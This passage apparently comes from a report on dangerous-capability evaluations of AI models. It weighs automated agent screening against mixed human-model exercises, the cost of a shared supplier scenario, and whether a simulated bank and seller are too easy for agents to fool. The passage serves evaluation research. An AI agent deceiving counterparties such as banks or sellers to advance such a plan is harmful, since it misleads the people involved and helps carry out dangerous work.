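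The tiered plan is weakest at its first tier, the screening, which can underestimate what a person could do with the model. An agent may fail because it ran out of tokens or could not wait for a bank's reply, while a person using the same model would have made a phone call. If organisers ran small mixed exercises only after alarming screening results, nobody would discover these underestimates. Organisers should therefore occasionally run such an exercise for a model that passed the screening comfortably.

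If agents complete nearly every simulated run, measuring how much the model helps a biologist matters less, because the biologist could have it carry out the whole plan except any physical work. The organisers would do better to spend the money checking whether the simulated bank and seller are too easy to fool.

Several developers could share the cost of the environment. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed that groups of organisations contribute to common sets of tasks, and expected "huge economies of scale". If four companies shared the supplier story, each would pay for about 85 of the 338 days of preparation. Sharing would help most with the smaller exercises, where preparation is a large part of the total cost. However, more people would know the scenario.

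The full exercise is too slow to use for deciding whether a company should release a particular model, but organisers can use it to test the cheaper tiers. They could include an older model and a newer one, then check whether people do better with the model that scored higher in the automated runs. If they don't, the screening needs redesigning before anyone relies on it again.
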